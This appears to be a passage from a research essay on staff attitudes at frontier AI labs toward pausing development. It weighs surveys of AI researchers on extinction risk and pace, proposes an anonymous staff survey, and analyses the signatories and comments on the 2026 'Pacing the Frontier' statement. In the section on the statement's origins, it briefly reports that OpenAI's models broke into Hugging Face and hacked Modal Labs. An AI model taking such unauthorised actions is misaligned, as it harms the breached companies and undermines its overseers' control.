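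The company's later statements take the same position. In June 2026 it said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. The July version of the policy, the fourth revision since February, still has a section of commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as keeping to a conditional pause but adding a reason to hurry, since Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve AI that improves itself. On that reading, an employee who signed Pacing the Frontier was asking to slow something the company considers essential to its business.

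### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake.

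Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose mild words for the press, but he had heard "the same people express fear privately." VandeHei and Allen (2026), who quote him in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, add that dozens of people they had spoken to inside the big AI companies had sounded increasingly frightened.

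Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his stock vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was two months short of receiving it. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he was sincere. His behaviour is therefore poorly explained by critics' claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The timing also suggests that Coxon, Anthropic's best-known dissenter, had been there for less than a year, since companies commonly release the first shares after twelve months.

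His comparison of the two companies is the most direct insider account of whether Anthropic has passed on its outlook. Nolan quotes his view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He said that Anthropic's staff do understand the risks, but feel they have to win the race because they trust no rival to act as responsibly. A pretraining researcher mostly meets other researchers, so he may not have known what the sales or finance teams thought.

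Hubinger replied that same night and agreed with Coxon about what staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. But he thought the company was trying its best, whereas Coxon had said it was not acting responsibly.

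Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, also backed part of what Coxon had said, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

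The reports by Nolan and by VandeHei and Allen don't name any current employee who publicly contradicted Coxon. Anyone who thought he was exaggerating had good reason to say nothing, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and his post was on its way to more than 115 million views. Neither report quotes Hubinger or Marks asking Anthropic to stop without other companies, and both men stayed at the company.

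Hubinger thinks there is a serious chance that the AI industry will kill everyone, and he supported Anthropic's first policy partly as a form of pause. But he stayed at the company after it dropped its promise to stop, so his estimate of the risk is a bad guide to how he would vote on a unilateral halt.

### Did growth change the staff, or did the company change its promises?

One explanation is that after thousands of people joined, a smaller share of the staff held the founders' outlook, and a promise that suited a company of worried effective altruists no longer suited its employees. Another is that the staff remained worried and the leaders changed the promise for other reasons.

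The history of the rewrite better fits the explanation that leaders changed the policy for other reasons. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees don't vote. Karnofsky, who led the work, came from the same movement as many of the early hires, and Kaplan, who defended it in the press, was already chief scientist in 2023. Their main argument was that stopping alone lets less careful people take the lead. Amodei made the same argument to Roose when Anthropic had 160 employees, so the most senior people may never have been very willing to stop alone.

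The fear also seems to have lasted, at least among researchers. An unnamed employee guessed 20% in 2023, and Hubinger guessed "greater than 10 percent" in 2026. The figures are similar, though two people's guesses can't establish a trend. Staff told a visiting reporter about their fears in 2023, and by 2026 a team leader was publishing his under his own name.

Marks's remark about seniority could support the claim that growth diluted concern about safety. He was describing AI developers in general, but if junior employees at Anthropic are less worried, growth has probably added many people who worry less than the company's veterans. However, Anthropic has lately hired mostly experienced technical staff, so some of its senior employees may be recent hires. Senior people may also worry more because they see the strongest models first, which would fit Kaplan's account of sceptics changing their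 minds.

Growth could also have changed the promise indirectly. Karnofsky wanted the most safety for the least "business pain," partly because he feared a backlash against rules that were too burdensome. If leaders weakened the policy because they doubted that thousands of newer colleagues would accept it, hiring influenced the outcome without any newcomer asking for the change. But his biggest objection was that some of the required security was out of reach, which would have been true for a company of any size.

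On the public evidence, it seems more likely that Anthropic's researchers stayed worried while its leaders gave up a promise few of them expected to keep. Almost none of that evidence is about the non-technical staff, who made up 44% of the company by 2026, and growth may have changed opinion most among them.

A survey of Anthropic's staff by job and year of hiring could separate the two explanations. If growth weakened the company's original concern about safety, people hired in 2025 and 2026 should be less worried than people who have done the same jobs since 2022. If that concern persisted, both groups should give similar estimates of the danger from AI and be about equally reluctant for Anthropic to stop development alone.

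The survey would miss early employees who left because the company had changed, so it would need to include former staff. Anthropic may already have better evidence. Employees had a year to discuss the new policy before the public saw it, and any written comments on the drafts would show who objected to losing the promise and when they joined.

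## What do surveys of AI researchers say about risk and slowing down?

Surveys of people who write papers about AI are the nearest substitute for a poll of lab staff. Most respondents work in universities, and most answered before OpenAI and Anthropic hired the bulk of their present staff, so the results describe the wider profession that the labs were then recruiting from.

### The University College London survey

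O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers. They listed 165,226 people who had posted papers between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before journals review them. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people, offering no payment. They report a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 answers, or 4.3% of those emailed.

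About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in companies or the public sector. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public.

The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, presents the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as a correction to alarming headlines.

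The 3% figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team counted worries about aligning or controlling AI (4.0%), human disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) separately. One person in the last category wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." Because an answer could go into as many as three categories, the four categories together make up at most 10% of answers, which is still a small minority but up to about three times the 3% figure.

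A researcher's single greatest worry about AI is also a poor measure of how dangerous they think it is. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction might still write "misinformation" because it is already happening.

About half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but also much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They also saw more benefits than risks overall (Tech Brew, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

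People who join a frontier lab are presumably more likely than other researchers to expect AGI. If the pattern holds for them, they would worry more about extinction than the average researcher and also be more in favor of developing AI quickly. Jacob Coxon describes his colleagues at Anthropic in similar terms, though a correlation in a general survey can't confirm his description.

### Do industry researchers differ from academics?

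O'Donovan and colleagues found mostly small differences between industry and academic researchers. Industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They worried more about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none mentioned the environment. Support for requiring AI companies to get explicit permission to train on people's work was 43% in industry and 47% in academia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Karanam reports that the 3% figure for existential risk was much the same in both groups.

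So working for a company does not, by itself, seem to make researchers much more or less afraid of extinction. But "industry" includes a bank's fraud-detection team as well as OpenAI, so averaging across it could hide a difference between frontier labs and other companies.

The survey can't have reached many lab employees. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 2,100 staff between them in mid-2024. Even if all of them had been on the list of authors and had replied at the same rate as other people, only about 54 would be in the final data. The true number must be much lower, because salespeople, lawyers and most product engineers don't post research papers. That is too few people to break down by company, let alone by job or year of hiring.

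Researchers disagree about whether scaling up current methods will produce AGI, and this split may matter more. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, an AI research association, in which 76% thought this was unlikely. OpenAI has bet heavily on scaling since about 2017, so researchers who think scaling won't lead to AGI have little reason to work there or to fear what it will build.

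### How wording moved the extinction estimates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers for probabilities instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022 the group invited half of the people who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) took part. In October 2023 it invited authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The group offered everyone a $50 reward after finding, in a small sample, that it substantially raised the response rate.

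One question in the 2023 survey was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. About 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is therefore not far out of line with other researchers' answers, although his covers only the next decade and the survey question had no deadline.

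A different random group was asked how likely the same outcome was to happen specifically because humans could not control advanced AI. In this group, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and the median was 10%, double the first group's. Every catastrophe caused by loss of control is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, but the estimates were. Part of the gap could be chance. Spelling out how the disaster would happen may also have made it easier to imagine.

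Every respondent also divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The worst outcome got a mean of only 9%, even though respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which ought to make extinction look more likely. Of the respondents, 38% gave that outcome at least 10%. Having to assign points to good outcomes too probably lowered the estimates.

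Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on machines beating humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. If wording can move an expert forecast by 69 years, replacing "pause" with "delay until it is safe" could easily change how many lab employees support a pause.

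The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as AI progressed. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys, although the 2023 respondents expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than those in 2022. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most university researchers could support giving it higher priority without giving anything up themselves.

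O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that the group focuses on existential risk. Part of the funding came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky used to run. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts may be poor forecasters. Accuracy hardly matters for predicting how staff would react to a pause, since people act on their beliefs whether or not they are right.

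The two projects also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because misuse and misinformation come near the top of researchers' concerns in both. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought so about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about a harm they consider certain.

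### Faster or slower?

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 also included a question about speed. It concerned the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers of the 675 people who got it:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
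| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In the survey, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress, a gap of about 25 people. The margin of error on that gap is about six points, so the two groups were effectively tied. Those who wanted slower progress held milder views, since three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower.

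The survey did not offer a pause as an option, although The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* presented these figures as an answer to whether AI development needs one. The closest option was "much slower," which about 32 people picked. Respondents also had to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally," which removes the usual objection that rivals would gain ground. A lab employee could therefore choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose every pause their own company might face.

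The tie is now three years old. It predates reasoning models, the Hugging Face break-in and most of the hiring at both companies, so it doesn't show what researchers think in 2026.

However, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This must be a different survey from the 2023 one, in which only about a third wanted slower progress. If the two surveys asked similar researchers similar questions, support for slowing down would have grown by more than 15 percentage points in three years. That is plausible after a year in which OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns.

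The comparison is shaky without the new survey's sampling frame, response rate and exact wording. "Slowing or stopping" groups people who want slightly slower progress with people who want none. The subject also changed from global AI progress to frontier AI. A medical imaging researcher at a university could want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without expecting delays to their own work, and might even welcome the chance to catch up. For someone at OpenAI, the same answer means slowing their own project.

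*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best remedies for each. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, with views converging as the risks become more apparent. It also notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. An Anthropic employee who told a pollster they wanted slower progress would therefore be agreeing with their chief executive.

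### The closest thing to a poll of lab staff

Only one of these projects specifically recruited staff from the frontier labs and compared them with academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

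Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that AI improving itself would lead to explosive growth.

Field and colleagues chose leading figures, so we can learn little from their sample about a typical engineer. Even if they had picked 25 researchers at random, a result of 20 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 60% to 90%. The difference between people at the labs and people outside them is more useful, because it goes beyond the UCL comparison of industry and academia. Those at the labs seem to take runaway progress more seriously. Someone who believes in it has more reason to want a pause, but also more reason to fear stopping while a rival continues.

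The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing group of experts in successive waves, as a survey of lab staff would need to do. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 people from policy think tanks. They made forecasts about AI in science and medicine. The industry professionals can work for any company, so the 57 in this wave can't represent lab staff.

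| Survey | Who took part | When | Answers | Response rate | Frontier lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at two conferences | Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | Not separated |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at five conferences and a journal | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Not separated |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | Summer 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | Not separated |
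| Field and colleagues | Leading researchers, by interview | Summer 2025 | 25 | – | Compared with academics |
| LEAP | A standing panel of experts | Summer 2025 | 277 | – | Not separated |

### Why these results can't be applied to the labs

Most lab employees never publish research, and those who do are mostly scientists, whose views may differ from those of engineers. O'Donovan and colleagues also worry that researchers will become harder to hear from as more of them move to companies that prefer secrecy. A survey sample of published authors may therefore represent the labs less well each year.

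Timing makes the mismatch worse. AI Impacts ran its survey in late 2023, and at least 83% of OpenAI's staff in March 2026 had joined since then, so even a poll of every OpenAI employee in October 2023 would have missed them.

None of the surveys covers commercial staff, and about 44% of Anthropic's employees are in non-technical jobs. If 35% of the technical staff wanted slower progress, as in the 2023 survey, the share across the company could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the non-technical staff agreed, to 64%, if all of them did. Better polling of researchers would not narrow that range.

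People who care about a subject are also more likely to answer questions about it. In a hypothetical company where 20% of staff back a pause, 33% of survey replies will favour one if a third of supporters and a sixth of everyone else respond. The figure falls to 22% if 80% of supporters and 70% of everyone else respond. Low response rates leave much more room for this error, and surveys of AI researchers have had rates of about 5% to 17%.

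*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event, who answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to a slightly different question and more than two years of AI progress.

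Grace and colleagues tried to prevent such a bias by keeping the invitations vague and paying people. They found no sign of a large bias, and only about 10% of their respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. But people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, so if they did reply more often, the averages are too high. In a survey of a lab's employees, the averages could instead be too low, because worried employees may be afraid that a manager will see their answers.

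The biggest problem is that none of these questions mentioned a downside for the respondent's employer. A researcher can say that safety research deserves more money, or that humanity would benefit from slower progress, without giving anything up. The answers help measure how many researchers think AI is dangerous and, less well, how many want a general slowdown, but not how many would accept a pause by their own company. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) do come from lab employees, but they don't show how many people read the statement and disagreed.

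### The survey nobody has published

A useful survey would go to everyone at a frontier lab, including the sales team and the lawyers, because its main purpose is to compare early staff with recent hires. A random sample might be cheaper, but it would include too few early staff. If a pollster picked 500 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at random, at most about 28 would have been there in late 2023, and a result based on 28 people has a margin of error of around 18 points.

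Each person would give the year they joined and their kind of job, which together could identify them, since a company may have only one lawyer who joined in 2022. The pollster could use broad groups, such as "commercial, joined before 2025," and publish nothing about any group smaller than about 20. A university or other outside body should hold the answers and give the company only the totals, because staff who suspect their manager can read their replies will give the answers they think the manager wants.

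The main question has to describe one specific pause. It could read: "Your company stops training more capable models for six months. Its main rivals carry on, and its shares lose 30% of their value. Would you support this decision?" Employees should get randomly assigned versions, much as AI Impacts varied its wording. In some, rivals would verifiably stop too, and the share loss might be zero, 10% or 30%. Comparing the versions would show how much support falls as the loss grows, and how much of the opposition depends on rivals continuing.

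The survey would have six versions, combining two assumptions about rivals with three sizes of loss. If 60% of Anthropic's staff replied, each version would get about 530 answers, enough to detect differences between versions of about six percentage points or more. That would be too coarse to distinguish staff's answers about a 10% loss from their answers about a 15% loss, but precise enough to tell whether they would accept a serious loss at all.

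The survey could easily also ask whether the employee would stay at the company through the pause. It could also repeat the AI Impacts question about extinction in its original words, so that lab staff could be compared with the conference authors surveyed in 2023. The answers would also show how closely fear of AI is correlated with willingness to stop building it.

The pollster should repeat the survey every year. If each employee made up a private code, their answers could be matched from year to year without names. Suppose support for the same pause fell from 50% to 35% over a year, but support among people who answered both times fell only from 50% to 48%. Nearly all of the fall would then come from people joining and leaving. If support among those who answered twice had also dropped to 35%, the cause would be something that changed their minds, such as a rising share price. Surveying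 people as they leave would help separate the effects of hiring and attrition.

A company might have good reasons to refuse to survey its staff about a pause. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its lawyers would probably not welcome a document recording how many employees think the next model should be delayed. Executives may also prefer not to know, since a clear majority for a pause would be hard to ignore. But if they guess wrong about staff opinion, they could lose employees they need.

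Outsiders could run a weaker version of such a survey without permission by contacting employees through professional networking sites. If one in ten of Anthropic's staff replied, that would be about 530 people. The pollsters could adjust for job and length of service, because the company has published some of those figures. But no adjustment would correct the bias if worried employees were more likely to reply, or more afraid to.

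## How many staff signed the 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement, and what does a signature show?

Pacing the Frontier appeared on July 28, 2026, with more than a thousand signatures from people at AI companies. No survey has reached nearly as many lab employees. But the signatories were self-selected, nobody asked the others why they didn't sign, and the statement's request is much milder than a pause.

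### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, which is only a few sentences long, asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Automated AI development means AI doing the research that produces the next AI. The statement says the leading companies think they could be close to automating this research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. It says society may need the option to gain time, but competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.

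The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now, and they don't describe the tools. These would presumably include a way to verify that rivals had slowed down too, and might include an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, mentioned antitrust rules in her comment as one obstacle to coordination. That helps explain why the employees went to a government instead of asking their bosses to coordinate directly.

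Some readers thought the statement asked for more than it did. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, describes top staff as urging the government "to slow the pace" of AI development. Many people who would sign a request for the means to slow AI development would refuse to sign one for an actual slowdown.

Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the mild wording was deliberate. He thought "pace" was better than "pause" or "slowdown" because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down or on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, called "pace" a weasel word. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates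 out of control." Mowshowitz preferred that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. If he is right, the total partly reflects how well the organisers judged what people would accept.

Mowshowitz's follow-up, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the statement, as saying that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate." On that reading, a lab could speed up considerably and still be pacing itself, which is very different from a costly pause.

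### Where the statement came from

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the language, so its employees were signing a text their employer had helped write.

Axios traces the mood behind the statement to three disclosures. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that went unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause and said Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, in the same incident.

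The break-in became public only a week before the statement did. That seems too short a time for people at rival companies to agree on a text, and Anthropic had been asking for something similar since June. The break-in therefore probably added signatures to a project already under way. Only one of the 70 public comments on the launch-day list, by a data engineer at Meta, mentions Hugging Face by name.

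Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that both companies endorsed the statement after it went live. Neither company promised to slow down. Anthropic linked the statement to its own June research. OpenAI said that AI might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

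Staff could also have a commercial reason to want orderly rules. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted individual models with little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. An employee who lived through that might want predictable rules without being especially afraid of AI.

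Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He rejects the suspicion that signatories had ulterior motives, such as wanting rules that keep out competitors. He also responds to the objection that China would never cooperate. Leading Chinese companies currently publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped, and he thinks this makes it easier for Americans to trust them than the reverse. However, outsiders could notice that a company had stopped publishing without knowing what it was training. His testimony is good evidence that people meant what they signed, but the statement doesn't mention a pause.

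### How many signed, and from which companies

A copy of the public *Pacing the Frontier* list made late on launch day has 1,134 signatories. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the same total. In the copy, 867 signatories gave a name, though a few of them used a pseudonym or only a first name, and the other 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous.

The total reached 1,293 on July 30 and 1,324 by August 2, the figure Willison gives. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300" in September, so the list seems to have grown very little after its first week. The signatures therefore reflect opinion in late July, before Jakub Pachocki's essay and that autumn's resignations.

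| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Estimated staff in July | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 4,700 to 5,600 | 10–11% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 to 8,000 | 4–7% |
| Google | 191 | not comparable | – |
| Meta | 62 | not comparable | – |
| Others | 18 | not comparable | – |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a headcount for July, so the share of each company's staff who signed has to be estimated. Subtracting two months of hiring, at 290 a month, from Anthropic's 5,300 employees at the end of September gives about 4,700 in late July, of whom 11% signed. The researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, found 5,567 people at Anthropic on LinkedIn. His count of signatories, made slightly later in the day, was 546, or 9.8%.

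Estimates of the share of OpenAI staff who signed differ. Trask counted 10,473 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn, which puts the share at 3.3%. But OpenAI planned to have only about 8,000 employees by December, and LinkedIn counts anyone who names the company as their employer, which can include contractors and former staff. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March. If hiring went to plan, it had about 6,000 by late July, and 5.5% of them signed. Anthropic's share was therefore about twice OpenAI's, and the headcounts would have to be badly wrong for OpenAI's share to be higher.

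These are launch-day shares. If the 190 people who signed over the next five days came from the same companies in the same proportions, Anthropic ended up at about 13% and OpenAI at about 6%.

The figures for Google and Meta can't be compared directly with the others. Trask divided 199 Google signatories by 10,219 people and got 1.9%, but his denominator seems to be Google DeepMind's headcount, while the signatories come from all over Google. They include O'Callahan and a security chief who deals with media companies for Google Cloud. Dividing by all of Google's well over 100,000 employees would give less than 0.2%, which would be just as misleading because most of them have nothing to do with training models. Meta's list similarly includes a network engineer and someone from the division that makes headsets. A fair comparison would need the number of people who build AI models at each company,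 which nobody has published.

### Which jobs the signatories do

Of the 867 signatories who gave a name, 484 also listed a job title or team. Those 484 are 43% of all signatories, so the tally below leaves out more than half.

| Title or team | Signatories |
|---|---|
| "Member of Technical Staff" | 257 |
| Research | 85 |
| Engineering | 46 |
| Safety, alignment or security | 42 |
| Sales or go-to-market | 9 |
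| Customer deployment | 5 |
| Recruiting | 3 |
| Other | 37 |

The largest group of signatories, those titled "Member of Technical Staff", is the least informative because OpenAI and Anthropic give that title to research scientists, safety researchers and engineers alike. So the 42 signatories with safety, alignment or security in their titles are a minimum for the number working in those areas. Evan Hubinger is listed with his safety title, but Samuel Marks and Jan Leike, who are also safety researchers, list no title.

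Only 14 signatories list commercial jobs, which is 3% of those who list a title. Six at Anthropic and three at OpenAI have sales or go-to-market titles, and the other five work on customer deployment. If commercial staff made up a tenth of the people who could have signed, and had signed and listed their titles as often as everyone else, there would be about 48 of them. Commercial jobs probably make up more than a tenth of the total at OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that counted the companies' job postings, found that go-to-market had become the largest hiring category at both, though postings show openings rather than current staff.

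This is the closest thing to evidence about sales staff's views, which are otherwise unknown. It suggests that they were less interested, but not that they were opposed. The link may have circulated only among research teams. Someone who sells subscriptions to hospitals may also see automated AI research as unrelated to their job. And some salespeople might have signed anonymously or without a title because customers could look them up.

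Senior people signed at a higher rate than other staff. Signatories include Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief AI scientist. By July 30 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had also signed. The higher rate could be because senior employees are the most concerned, as Marks remarked, or because organisers approached famous people first.

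Some of the signatories are people whose cooperation a pause would most require. At least six at OpenAI list pretraining in their titles. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. He did not say that Anthropic should slow down.

### What the commenters wanted

Seventy signatories left a comment, and these comments are better evidence of why they signed than the list itself. The comments range from a single line to several paragraphs, so sorting them requires some judgement.

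About ten want AI development to slow down now or soon. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a "near-future negotiated slowdown." Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down." That count includes people who left vaguer comments, such as an Anthropic employee who said only that things were going too fast. Without them, the number is about six.

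About 18 signers want only the option of pacing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but called having the option "a no-brainer." Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that may never be necessary, but wanted it designed before a crisis. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, was more reluctant. He expects pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one.

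The remaining 42 or so express general worry or call for regulation, safety research or cooperation without saying whether anyone should slow down. One Anthropic employee said that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research rather than doing less research.

People in all of these groups say others must slow down too, and roughly 30 of the 70 mention coordination, international cooperation or acting collectively. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Leo Gao, one of the strongest supporters of a slowdown on the list, said that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally.

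None of the 70 commenters asked their own employer to stop alone. The statement was about international tools, so that request would have been off topic, but several commenters went well beyond the text. An Anthropic operations manager called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do," but still didn't write that Anthropic should stop.

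Commenters are an unusual group, making up about 6% of signatories. Fourteen of Meta's 62 signatories left a comment (23%), compared with 22 of Anthropic's 533 (4%). A likely reason is that signing at Meta took more initiative. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and the company endorsed it, so many people there may have signed quickly, whereas the few at Meta who came across the statement and signed it probably cared about it a lot.

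### Why a signature is not a vote for a pause

The signatures show that at least 10% of Anthropic's staff and at least 4% of OpenAI's wanted the US government to help build these tools. The real figures are surely higher, since most people who agree with a petition never sign it. The signatures don't set a minimum or a maximum for how many staff support a costly pause.

The signature counts aren't a minimum for the number of staff who want a pause, because many signatories oppose one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed but promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever." Jared Kaplan signed five months after defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who both later quit in protest,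 also signed, and their entries look just like Kaplan's.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed the statement as written but found its tone too hopeful. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40%, though he warns that the number changes from day to day. He and Hadfield signed the same sentence, and only their comments elsewhere show that they might agree on little else.

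Signing also carried little risk. The request is not binding, it is addressed to the US government rather than the signatories' managers, and people could sign anonymously. Once leaders had signed, an employee had little reason to fear for their career. It is not clear how many of the first 1,134 signatories knew that leaders had signed. Most of them must have signed before the public launch, and so before the companies endorsed the statement, though news that the chief executive had signed would have spread quickly inside Anthropic.

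In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an earlier statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind among the signatories. No leader of those companies had signed. Nine months later, 89 times as many people from Anthropic signed Pacing the Frontier.

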